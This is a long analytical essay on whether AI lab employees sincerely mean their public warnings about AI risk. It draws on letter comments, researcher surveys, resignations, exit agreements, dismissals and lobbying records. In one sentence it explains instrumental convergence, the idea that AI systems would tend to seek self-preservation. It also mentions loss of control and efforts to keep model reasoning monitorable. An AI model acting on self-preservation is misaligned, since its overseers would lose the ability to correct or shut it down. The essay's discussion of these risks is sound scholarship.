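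- Misuse: people could use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or to make weapons.

| Employer | Comments | Competitive pressure | Loss of control | Need for preparation | Misuse | None of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 22 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Google | 16 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 14 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Thinking Machines and Inherent | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
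| All | 70 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 7 | 28 |

Some of the comments were hard to classify. For example, Michael Thiessen of Google wants to "ensure the future remains human", which counts here as a worry about control. Another reader could easily put several comments in different categories, so small differences in the table are not meaningful.

The 28 comments in the last column are mostly short or general. Teddy Lee of Anthropic wrote only, "Seat belts and speed limits save lives." Others wrote that AI was moving too fast but named no cause or particular danger. Max Kaufmann, also of Anthropic, was "quite scared of the pace of progress".

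OpenAI employees mentioned competition in nine of their 15 comments, and Anthropic employees in five of 22. The two companies compete with each other, so the difference may be chance, or it may reflect how people talk inside each company. Misuse came up rarely, although it was near the top of researchers' worries in a large survey two years earlier. But the letter is about automated research, and people commenting on a text tend to stick to its subject.

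None of the employees complained about open models or careless small companies, though one might expect some to if they were signing to get rules that hurt their competitors. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI argued that rules should also cover the models companies keep to themselves, which would mean more scrutiny for OpenAI. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" and firmly opposed regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. However, an employee who wanted to hurt a rival would be unlikely to say so in public.

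There is a little more support for the hype account. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month and have made progress much faster. Alex Cloud, another Anthropic employee, wrote code personally a year earlier and now gives Claude, the company's model, high-level instructions instead. These accounts are good advertisements for a company that would soon sell its shares to the public, but they are also the kind of first-hand evidence outsiders need to judge whether automated research is close. An anonymous colleague complained that politicians and other outsiders still suspect the capabilities "might be marketing".

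Other comments would make poor advertising. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the security skills of the best models, but worried that even mediocre ones could attack hospitals. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics." Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote, in a post that Zvi reproduces, that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder.

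Several commenters weren't sure about the letter's request. Danny Sawyer of Google expected that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the tools but wanted the United States to keep its lead.

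This variety suggests that people wrote their own comments rather than repeating a company line. But the comments were public, and most of the commenters knew their managers could read them. The other 94% of signatories gave no explanation on the list.

### Answers that nobody can trace

Signing a letter can bring praise, publicity or trouble at work. These are much less likely when someone answers a confidential survey, because readers see only the totals. Respondents could still exaggerate to influence the result, but one answer among thousands makes hardly any difference.

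The best-known survey of AI researchers' views on extinction is from 2023, when the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. One question asked how likely AI was to one day cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 responses. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

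The same paper shows how much it matters who answers. Its authors put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a Harvard University event, and the median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%. Attendees chose to come, as signatories choose to sign, and the authors think this self-selection was probably part of the reason for the difference, though the wording had also changed slightly and more than two years had passed.

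Some researchers thought the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that they objected to how the questions were framed and to AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from Open Philanthropy, also a major funder of the Center for AI Safety. A more basic objection is that knowing how to build a neural network doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of humanity.

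A team at University College London (UCL) raised that objection and ran a survey without any forecasts. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited.

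One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% covers only answers about existential risk. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% about people losing their power to act or their sense of purpose. Together these make at most 10.4%, since some answers fell into more than one category. Of the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, 30% mentioned loss of control. The gap shows that the letter's signatories are unusual, but it doesn't show that they are insincere, because people who sign a letter about AI escaping human control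 can be expected to care more about the subject than the average researcher does.

A researcher could easily give the typical answer to both surveys, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of widespread fraud may well name fraud as the main worry, but might also sign a letter about extinction because 5% is a terrible risk for a whole species. The question about the main worry allowed only one answer, so the result doesn't show how many researchers also fear extinction.

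Both results suit the people who produced them. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk, and it found that researchers take that risk seriously. The UCL team thinks the public debate pays too much attention to existential risk, and it found that few researchers put it first. I doubt either team distorted its data, but each chose a question that was likely to bring out its concern.

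Some respondents in the UCL data share the suspicion of AI companies. More respondents named hype as their main worry (5.1%) than existential risk, while 3.9% named the concentration of power and 3.2% the development of AI for profit.

The UCL respondents were also optimistic about AI, with 87% saying its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks and only 9% saying the risks were greater. Yet they thought it was more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits, according to the team's first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

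About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable. They were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed) and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Fear and enthusiasm were therefore both linked to the same belief about AGI even in this mostly academic sample, and not only among lab executives, who can look like hypocrites when they warn about AI while racing to build it. The fearful and enthusiastic respondents were not necessarily the same people, however.

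### How much the wording matters

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how far they agreed with a list of statements. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 (about 10%) took part, most of them academics.

Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. A campaigner could quote the first result and a sceptic the second, but at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 120%.

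Field also tested what the experts knew about AI safety. Almost two thirds had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but it could equally be that people who are already worried read more about it. When participants read a short text about AI, in most cases a warning, their opinions hardly changed.

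All these surveys took place well over a year before the Hugging Face break-in. Cloud's comment about no longer writing code suggests how much the work can change in a year, so researchers might answer differently today.

### Do academics worry less than lab staff?

If the warnings had mainly commercial motives, academics who own no shares in AI companies should worry less than lab employees. Several surveys compare researchers at universities and companies, and they don't support this prediction.

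The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 US experts from 21 AI conferences in 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report that 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The experts without a company salary were therefore more worried, although the question was about trust rather than catastrophe, and people may naturally think well of the companies that employ them.

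In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). O'Donovan and colleagues don't report a difference between sectors on existential risk.

Field's results point the same way but are only weak evidence. People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The industry group had at most 18 people, so the standard error of the difference is at least 0.3, as large as the difference itself. The difference could easily be due to chance.

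On this evidence, company researchers are no more worried than academics and may be slightly calmer. If a financial stake affects their answers at all, it may make them play down the danger. But these surveys group together everyone who works for a company, including an engineer who improves product recommendations for an online shop and has no reason to care about Anthropic's share price.

Only one of these studies looks at frontier labs separately. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people, all anonymous, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere.

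Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles and more sceptical about explosive growth. Most of those who showed little concern were academics. The prediction therefore holds here, since academics without a commercial stake worry less about the danger described in the latest letters.

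The interviewees had several explanations for this. One former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had seen progress overtake one sceptical argument after another. Others said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities and join the labs. The more sceptical interviewees said that labs have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they depend on investors.

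Academics are under pressure too. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics feared losing their funding. If that is right, some academics may be more worried than they admit, and self-interest influences their apparent calm as much as it influences the labs' warnings.

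The lab researchers' anonymity is some evidence that they were sincere, because they got no personal credit for describing these worries. Some also had doubts about strict rules. One said that banning AI progress beyond a fixed threshold might mean "actively harming ourselves", and another called verifying compliance "a nightmare". People who wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors probably wouldn't say this. These objections fit the reputation account better, because a lab can express concern and oppose hard limits without giving up much. They also fit an honest belief that the limits wouldn't work.

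Twenty-five interviews can't settle the matter. The researchers invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through recommendations and their own contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. This may have made the sample more worried. One person sorted most of the answers into themes, and no second person checked the sorting.

None of these studies properly separates lab employees who own shares from academics who don't. Even a large survey that did so might not reveal the effect of money, because the two groups also differ in what they have seen and why they chose their jobs. Researchers would learn more by questioning the same people before they joined a lab and again a few years later, when they owned a lot of its shares. They could also compare colleagues at one lab who plan to keep their shares with colleagues who have pledged to give most of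 them away. If those two groups were equally worried, private wealth would be an unlikely explanation.

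## What signing costs the people who sign

Anyone can leave a financial motive out of an interview, but giving up a fortune is hard to fake. When people accept a large loss they could have avoided, and do so to give a warning, greed is a poor explanation for the warning. An employee fired without notice also loses a salary, but that reveals much less about what the employee believes.

The two clearest sacrifices by people who signed open letters about AI came when they left their jobs, which put much more at risk than signing did. In April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign its exit papers, expecting this to cost most of his family's wealth. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his first shares there vested.

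### OpenAI's exit agreements

The papers Kokotajlo refused to sign contained a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed that OpenAI's version lasted for life and that former employees broke it even by admitting it existed. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Piper adds that people who declined to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company, could lose all their vested equity. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, so OpenAI was in effect requiring people to stay silent to keep pay they had already earned.

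Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to the New York Times, and he guessed it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and never would. In the same message, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The documents make his claim not to have known harder to believe, though chief executives do sign things they haven't read. Before the end of May, OpenAI had promised to release former staff from one-sided non-disparagement agreements and never to cancel vested equity.

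Kokotajlo kept the equity, but in April, when OpenAI's written threat still stood, he expected to lose it. That expectation is evidence about his motives, because someone who wanted to make OpenAI shares more valuable by exaggerating the power of its models would hardly begin by giving the shares up.

The agreements also affect how to read the older letters. A former OpenAI employee who didn't sign a letter before May 2024 may have disagreed with it, or may have been under a contract that made endorsing it expensive. Even after that, outsiders couldn't easily tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* notes that few people had publicly confirmed their release. It borrows an idea from companies that used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret demand for customer data, and could delete the statement if they received one. Former employees who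 are free to criticise OpenAI can likewise say so, which makes the others' silence more informative.

Anthropic put non-disparagement terms in some of its exit agreements too, apparently without threatening anyone's vested equity.

### Right to Warn

Kokotajlo helped to organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which came out on 4 June 2024. Its signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than they have to tell anyone, so staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks in question weren't illegal. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

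1. No agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
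4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous process first, once a company has an adequate one.

The signatories were asking for protections they might use themselves, so in one sense the request was self-interested. But the right to criticise an employer is of very little use to someone with no criticism to make, and it is hard to see how OpenAI or Google would profit from granting it.

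Eight of the 13 signatories had already left their companies. Of the five who hadn't, four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The anonymity of the four OpenAI employees is decent evidence that the fear of retaliation described in the letter was real. It also made signing safer, so their signatures are weaker evidence than Nanda's that they believed what the letter said.

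Kokotajlo risked less by signing the letter in June than by refusing to sign the exit papers in April, because OpenAI had since withdrawn its threat to vested equity. The withdrawal also applied to the other former employees who signed the letter, though they had to trust OpenAI to stand by it.

Platformer complained that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The letter was vague partly because of confidentiality agreements; even Kokotajlo was still bound by the one he signed when he joined. As a result, outsiders could not check the letter's claims, and it probably broke no contract. Publishing an internal document would have been far riskier for the signers and far more informative.

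Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it already had an integrity hotline for staff and a safety committee. A company hotline meets part of the second principle, but it doesn't give staff a route to a regulator or an independent organisation. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from reprisals, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

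That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what staff could publish.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was one of the 533 Anthropic employees listed as signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. Six weeks later he resigned in a post on X. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him describing Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks but "locked in a race to get there first."

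He resigned after four months at Anthropic, where employees must stay for six before any shares vest. His would have vested in about early November. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Nolan reported at the time that Anthropic was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, so he must have known roughly what he was giving up. After four months he presumably had far less than the company's $40 million average, but someone who only wanted attention could have waited until November and received the shares too.

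Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. That may have made the loss easier to bear, and it could give him a financial motive to criticise Anthropic. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, writing that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," so it seems unlikely that he was trying to help its valuation.

He was also more restrained than someone seeking publicity would need to be, since an invented scandal would have made a better story. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but that he was worried about what competitive pressure would do in future.

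Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon denied the fears were a "marketing stunt". His case supports his denial, although Anthropic could still have benefited from the warning against his wishes.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried. They gave up much less than Coxon, because they kept their jobs and any shares they had, and their chief executive had been warning about AI for years. But companies usually want their staff to say very little in the weeks before a share offering, and a marketing department would not say that the company had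 no plan.

When Coxon signed in July, his signature was weak evidence of how worried he was, because signing a letter that Anthropic endorsed was easy. His resignation shows that he was worried enough to give up his job. Some of the other 532 signatories may be just as worried, but one resignation is little evidence of that.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluation group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

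The fired researchers and OpenAI disagree about why they lost their jobs. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but did not disclose the specific violations.

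Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was working out its policies as it went. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

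Wang says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to a news site about the company's Astra model.

Both sides could be partly right. Researchers who were trying to win an outside auditor's trust may have shared more than a company lawyer would have liked, under rules that were unclear at the time. An outsider can't say whether the punishment was fair without knowing what OpenAI thinks the researchers shared.

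The dismissals are weaker evidence of belief than Coxon's resignation, because the researchers didn't choose them. The researchers also had an ordinary reason to publish a letter, to clear their names. But most of their recommendations would do little for them personally. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, stop developments that make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outsiders. They did not ask for their jobs back. If they still own OpenAI equity, granting the second request could lower its value, since a company that refuses to build a certain kind of model may fall behind competitors that build it.

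Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the letter credits her with coining the term "pacing" for what it requested. Korbak says he heard from OpenAI's head of safety, who also signed the letter, that the company no longer trusted him. So people who endorsed the same sentence about tools for a slowdown could still be on opposite sides of a dispute about what outsiders should see.

None of this suggests that OpenAI punished anyone for signing, but the three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are right, OpenAI staff will sign fewer critical letters, and each signature will be stronger evidence that the signer means it.

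### Contradicting an employer while working there

Some employees openly disagree with management and keep their jobs. The best example is the staff letter on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and would have protected employees who reported dangers. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked the governor to sign the bill.

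| Employer | Position on the bill | What a serving employee did by signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Contradicted the company |
| Google | Opposed | Contradicted the company |
| Meta | Opposed | Contradicted the company |
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Went slightly further than the company |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | Agreed with the owner |

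A signature from a serving OpenAI employee was therefore much better evidence of belief than one from an xAI employee. Former employees couldn't lose a job they had left, though a future employer might hold the letter against them. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the signatories were asking for a rule that would bind their own companies. For those who held shares in these companies, the rule would also have imposed a cost on their own investment. That cost would have been small, because safety plans are cheap compared with training a model, and nobody had to bear it after the governor vetoed the bill.

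The disagreement in July 2026 reached the top of Meta. Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for." On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg mocked the other labs' talk of doom and told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", as The Next Web reported. Other senior Meta researchers also signed, including Dawn Song, a vice-president, and Summer Yue, who directs its work on alignment and risk.

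Contradicting Zuckerberg in public can't have been comfortable for Zhao, but the risk was probably modest. A chief scientist is expensive to replace, and rival labs would gladly hire one. The letter also doesn't mention open models, so Zhao could support it without opposing Zuckerberg on the subject Meta cared about most. A junior engineer at Meta who signed by name may have taken a bigger risk.

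Owning Meta shares doesn't explain much about why Zhao signed. Meta has advertising income, so it has less to lose from a slowdown in AI than Anthropic does. It is also behind the leading labs and might benefit from a chance to catch up. Its shareholders therefore have a possible reason to like the letter, but that reason apparently didn't persuade Zuckerberg, the largest shareholder.

### Signing with the company's approval

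Most signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* were far easier to give. An OpenAI employee could see that the company's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety had signed. OpenAI had endorsed the text, and Axios reported that Altman had told reporters pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders had also signed.

So many senior people signed that an employee might have worried about not signing, and a signature given to please a manager is almost worthless as evidence of belief. But only about one in ten Anthropic employees and one in thirty at OpenAI signed on the first day, so few people can have felt much pressure. OpenAI's total had reached 394 by the time of the October letter, still a small minority of its staff.

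### What dissenters can gain

Someone who loses a job by dissenting can still end up better off overall, because dissent can lead to a better job. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complained publicly about its attitude to safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Ziegler, who signed Right to Warn as a former OpenAI employee, now works at Anthropic too. Anyone who joined Anthropic in 2024 has probably made a great deal of money from its shares. Nanda signed under his real name and still works at Google, so signing doesn't seem to have ended his career either.

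In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than 20 other experts in asking two state attorneys general to stop the company from removing its nonprofit's control over the business. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said that some of "these former employees" now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The group replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed worked there, Goldman (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Several of them may have had a financial reason not to sign. OpenAI needed the change to secure all of a $40 billion investment, so any signatory who still held OpenAI equity was opposing a change likely to increase its value.

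Other dissenters have found an audience or funding. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, the research group that published options for pacing American labs a week after the July letter. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and the speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify at a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Zvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's disputed dismissal from OpenAI in 2024. Aschenbrenner became famous for an essay predicting superintelligence, then started an investment fund that bets on AI, and he may well be richer than if he had stayed at OpenAI.

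These gains weaken the evidence from personal sacrifice, but not by much in the strongest cases. Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on fame when he refused the exit papers, and most people who resign on principle never get 115 million views, though we hear about the ones who do. The gains matter more for a researcher who already has an offer from a rival lab and may lose nothing by resigning publicly. As more researchers resign this way and rivals keep hiring them, public resignations will become weaker evidence.

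### How much shares affect the decision to sign

A letter's effect on the share price is almost irrelevant to an ordinary employee's decision to sign. Suppose an Anthropic employee has $10 million in shares and expects *Pacing the Frontier* to lower the company's value by 1%, a loss of $100,000 for the employee. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, so if they all mattered equally, the employee's own signature accounted for about $88 of that loss. If the letter instead raised the company's value by 1%, the employee would gain about $88 by signing.

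The risk of losing unvested shares matters far more. Suppose the same employee has another $3 million in shares that will vest only if they stay, and thinks there is a 1% chance of being dismissed for signing. The expected loss is $30,000, more than 300 times the effect through the share price. When the employer endorses the letter, that risk falls to almost nothing. This is why unsold shares could discourage a current OpenAI employee from signing the SB 1047 letter in 2024 but had little influence on the decision to sign *Pacing the Frontier* two years later.

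Vested shares are different if the company can't take them back. OpenAI's 2024 promise not to do so therefore reduced the financial risk of dissent for everyone who had been there a long time. A private company can still have some influence over former staff, because it usually decides who may sell in the share sales it arranges. An IPO removes most of that influence after any waiting period, so former Anthropic employees should soon find it easier to criticise the company.

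The calculation is different for a founder. If a letter changes the value of a founder's $5 billion stake (an invented figure) by 1%, and the founder's signature accounts for a tenth of that effect, the signature raises or lowers the value of the stake by $5 million. That is enough to take a commercial motive seriously, although someone with $5 billion may not care much about another $5 million.

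In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, suggests a better test of Dario Amodei's worry than his signature. He points out that Amodei is "very concerned about all this" but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Amodei could answer that a lab without the money would fall behind less careful ones, which is also the usual reason for not slowing down alone. But he gave up very little by signing the letter, and would have given up more by delaying the IPO.

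## What the companies do apart from the letters

An executive could back up a warning by delaying a share offering or by supporting a strict law. There is more evidence about the labs' positions on laws, because legislators have been asking them about real bills since before the first letter. If the labs' leaders believe the warnings, their lobbyists should support rules that bind the labs. If the leaders want regulatory capture, the lobbyists should ask for rules that hurt smaller rivals most. Most of the big labs have usually asked for fewer rules, including for themselves.

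### What they told legislators

The table covers the four companies with the most signatories on *Pacing the Frontier*. The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, and the 2025 code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with it.

| Company | Europe | SB 1047 (2024) | State rules in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Argued against treating general-purpose models as high-risk, later signed the code | Opposed | Wanted federal rules to override state ones |
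| Anthropic | Signed the code | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Endorsed SB 53, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules |
| Google | Wanted the burden to fall on companies that put models to risky uses, later signed the code | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
| Meta | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |

OpenAI's requests changed the most. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Days later, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how much frontier AI could improve each year and suggested an international inspectorate for superintelligence, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Their proposal, which AI Impacts (2023) includes in a collection of the labs' statements on governance, is close to what *Pacing the Frontier* asked for three years later, but more specific.

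In Brussels, by contrast, OpenAI had argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to European Commission documents that Time magazine published in June 2023. Under the AI Act, a high-risk label brings duties such as human oversight and documentation. The draft that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

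These positions can be reconciled. Someone who fears superintelligence may see little point in heavy paperwork for GPT-3, and OpenAI's proposal was explicitly about future systems. But we would also expect companies to favor strict rules later and light ones now if the distraction account is right.

By May 2025 Altman had also changed his mind about licensing, telling senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". This fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to shut out competitors, because by 2025 it was richer and had more competitors. It fits better with the theory that labs support rules for the sake of their reputation while the rules are hypothetical.

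Anthropic's record is harder to classify, because it helped to weaken SB 1047 and then gave the bill lukewarm support. In July 2024, it declined to support the bill as written and asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had happened and the removal of a planned new regulator. Legislators made some of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53, which oversimplifies its position on SB 1047.

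The amendments would have eased the bill's requirements for every developer it covered, not only Anthropic. SB 53 is even stronger evidence against regulatory capture, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At least in this case, that supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic favours rules that spare small companies.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The idea came back. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, wrote in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies were asking for an end to state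 laws, a regulator of their own and immunity from laws against collusion. Teachout sees all three as ways to escape ordinary law. That description fits some companies better than others, since Anthropic, at least in 2025, opposed the ban on enforcing state laws.

Most experts seem to worry about the kind of capture Teachout describes. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy. The specialists mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Yann LeCun has made nearly the opposite accusation, that the labs want strict rules to keep out open models.

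Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. An open letter can set an agenda even if it asks for nothing specific, so the study gives some support to the distraction account. But Wei and colleagues collected opinions about influence and did not measure how much any company had.

### Political money

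American companies have to disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on. Outside lobbying firms register too, as the Washington firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid did for Anthropic. The forms don't show which side a client took, so they are a better guide to how much a company cares about a subject than to what it wants.

In 2024, by their own disclosures, Anthropic spent about $720,000 on lobbying in Washington, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Meta more than $24 million. Meta also lobbies on privacy, advertising and children's safety, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Still, Meta, whose chief executive complains about "doom", had far more lobbying power there than Anthropic or OpenAI, which were warning about it.

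Election spending is easier to interpret. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new super PAC called Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light, national AI rules. Brockman had co-written OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate. He donated personally, and a person can consistently want one strong international rule and no state rules, but nobody has spent $100 million on promoting the inspectorate.

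Meta set up super PACs of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The sum was small for a company of its size, but far more than it had spent on lobbying in 2024. The donation also made enemies of people in power, which a company looking only for favours would try to avoid.

### Elon Musk and xAI

Critics who think the pause letter was a commercial manoeuvre usually cite Elon Musk, who signed it and then launched a competitor to OpenAI. Musk had already incorporated that company, xAI, on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter was published, which makes the timing look worse for him.

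| Date (2023) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late February | The Information reports that Musk has approached researchers about a rival to OpenAI |
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI in Nevada |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March | The letter becomes news |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI to the public |
| Early November | xAI releases its first model, Grok |

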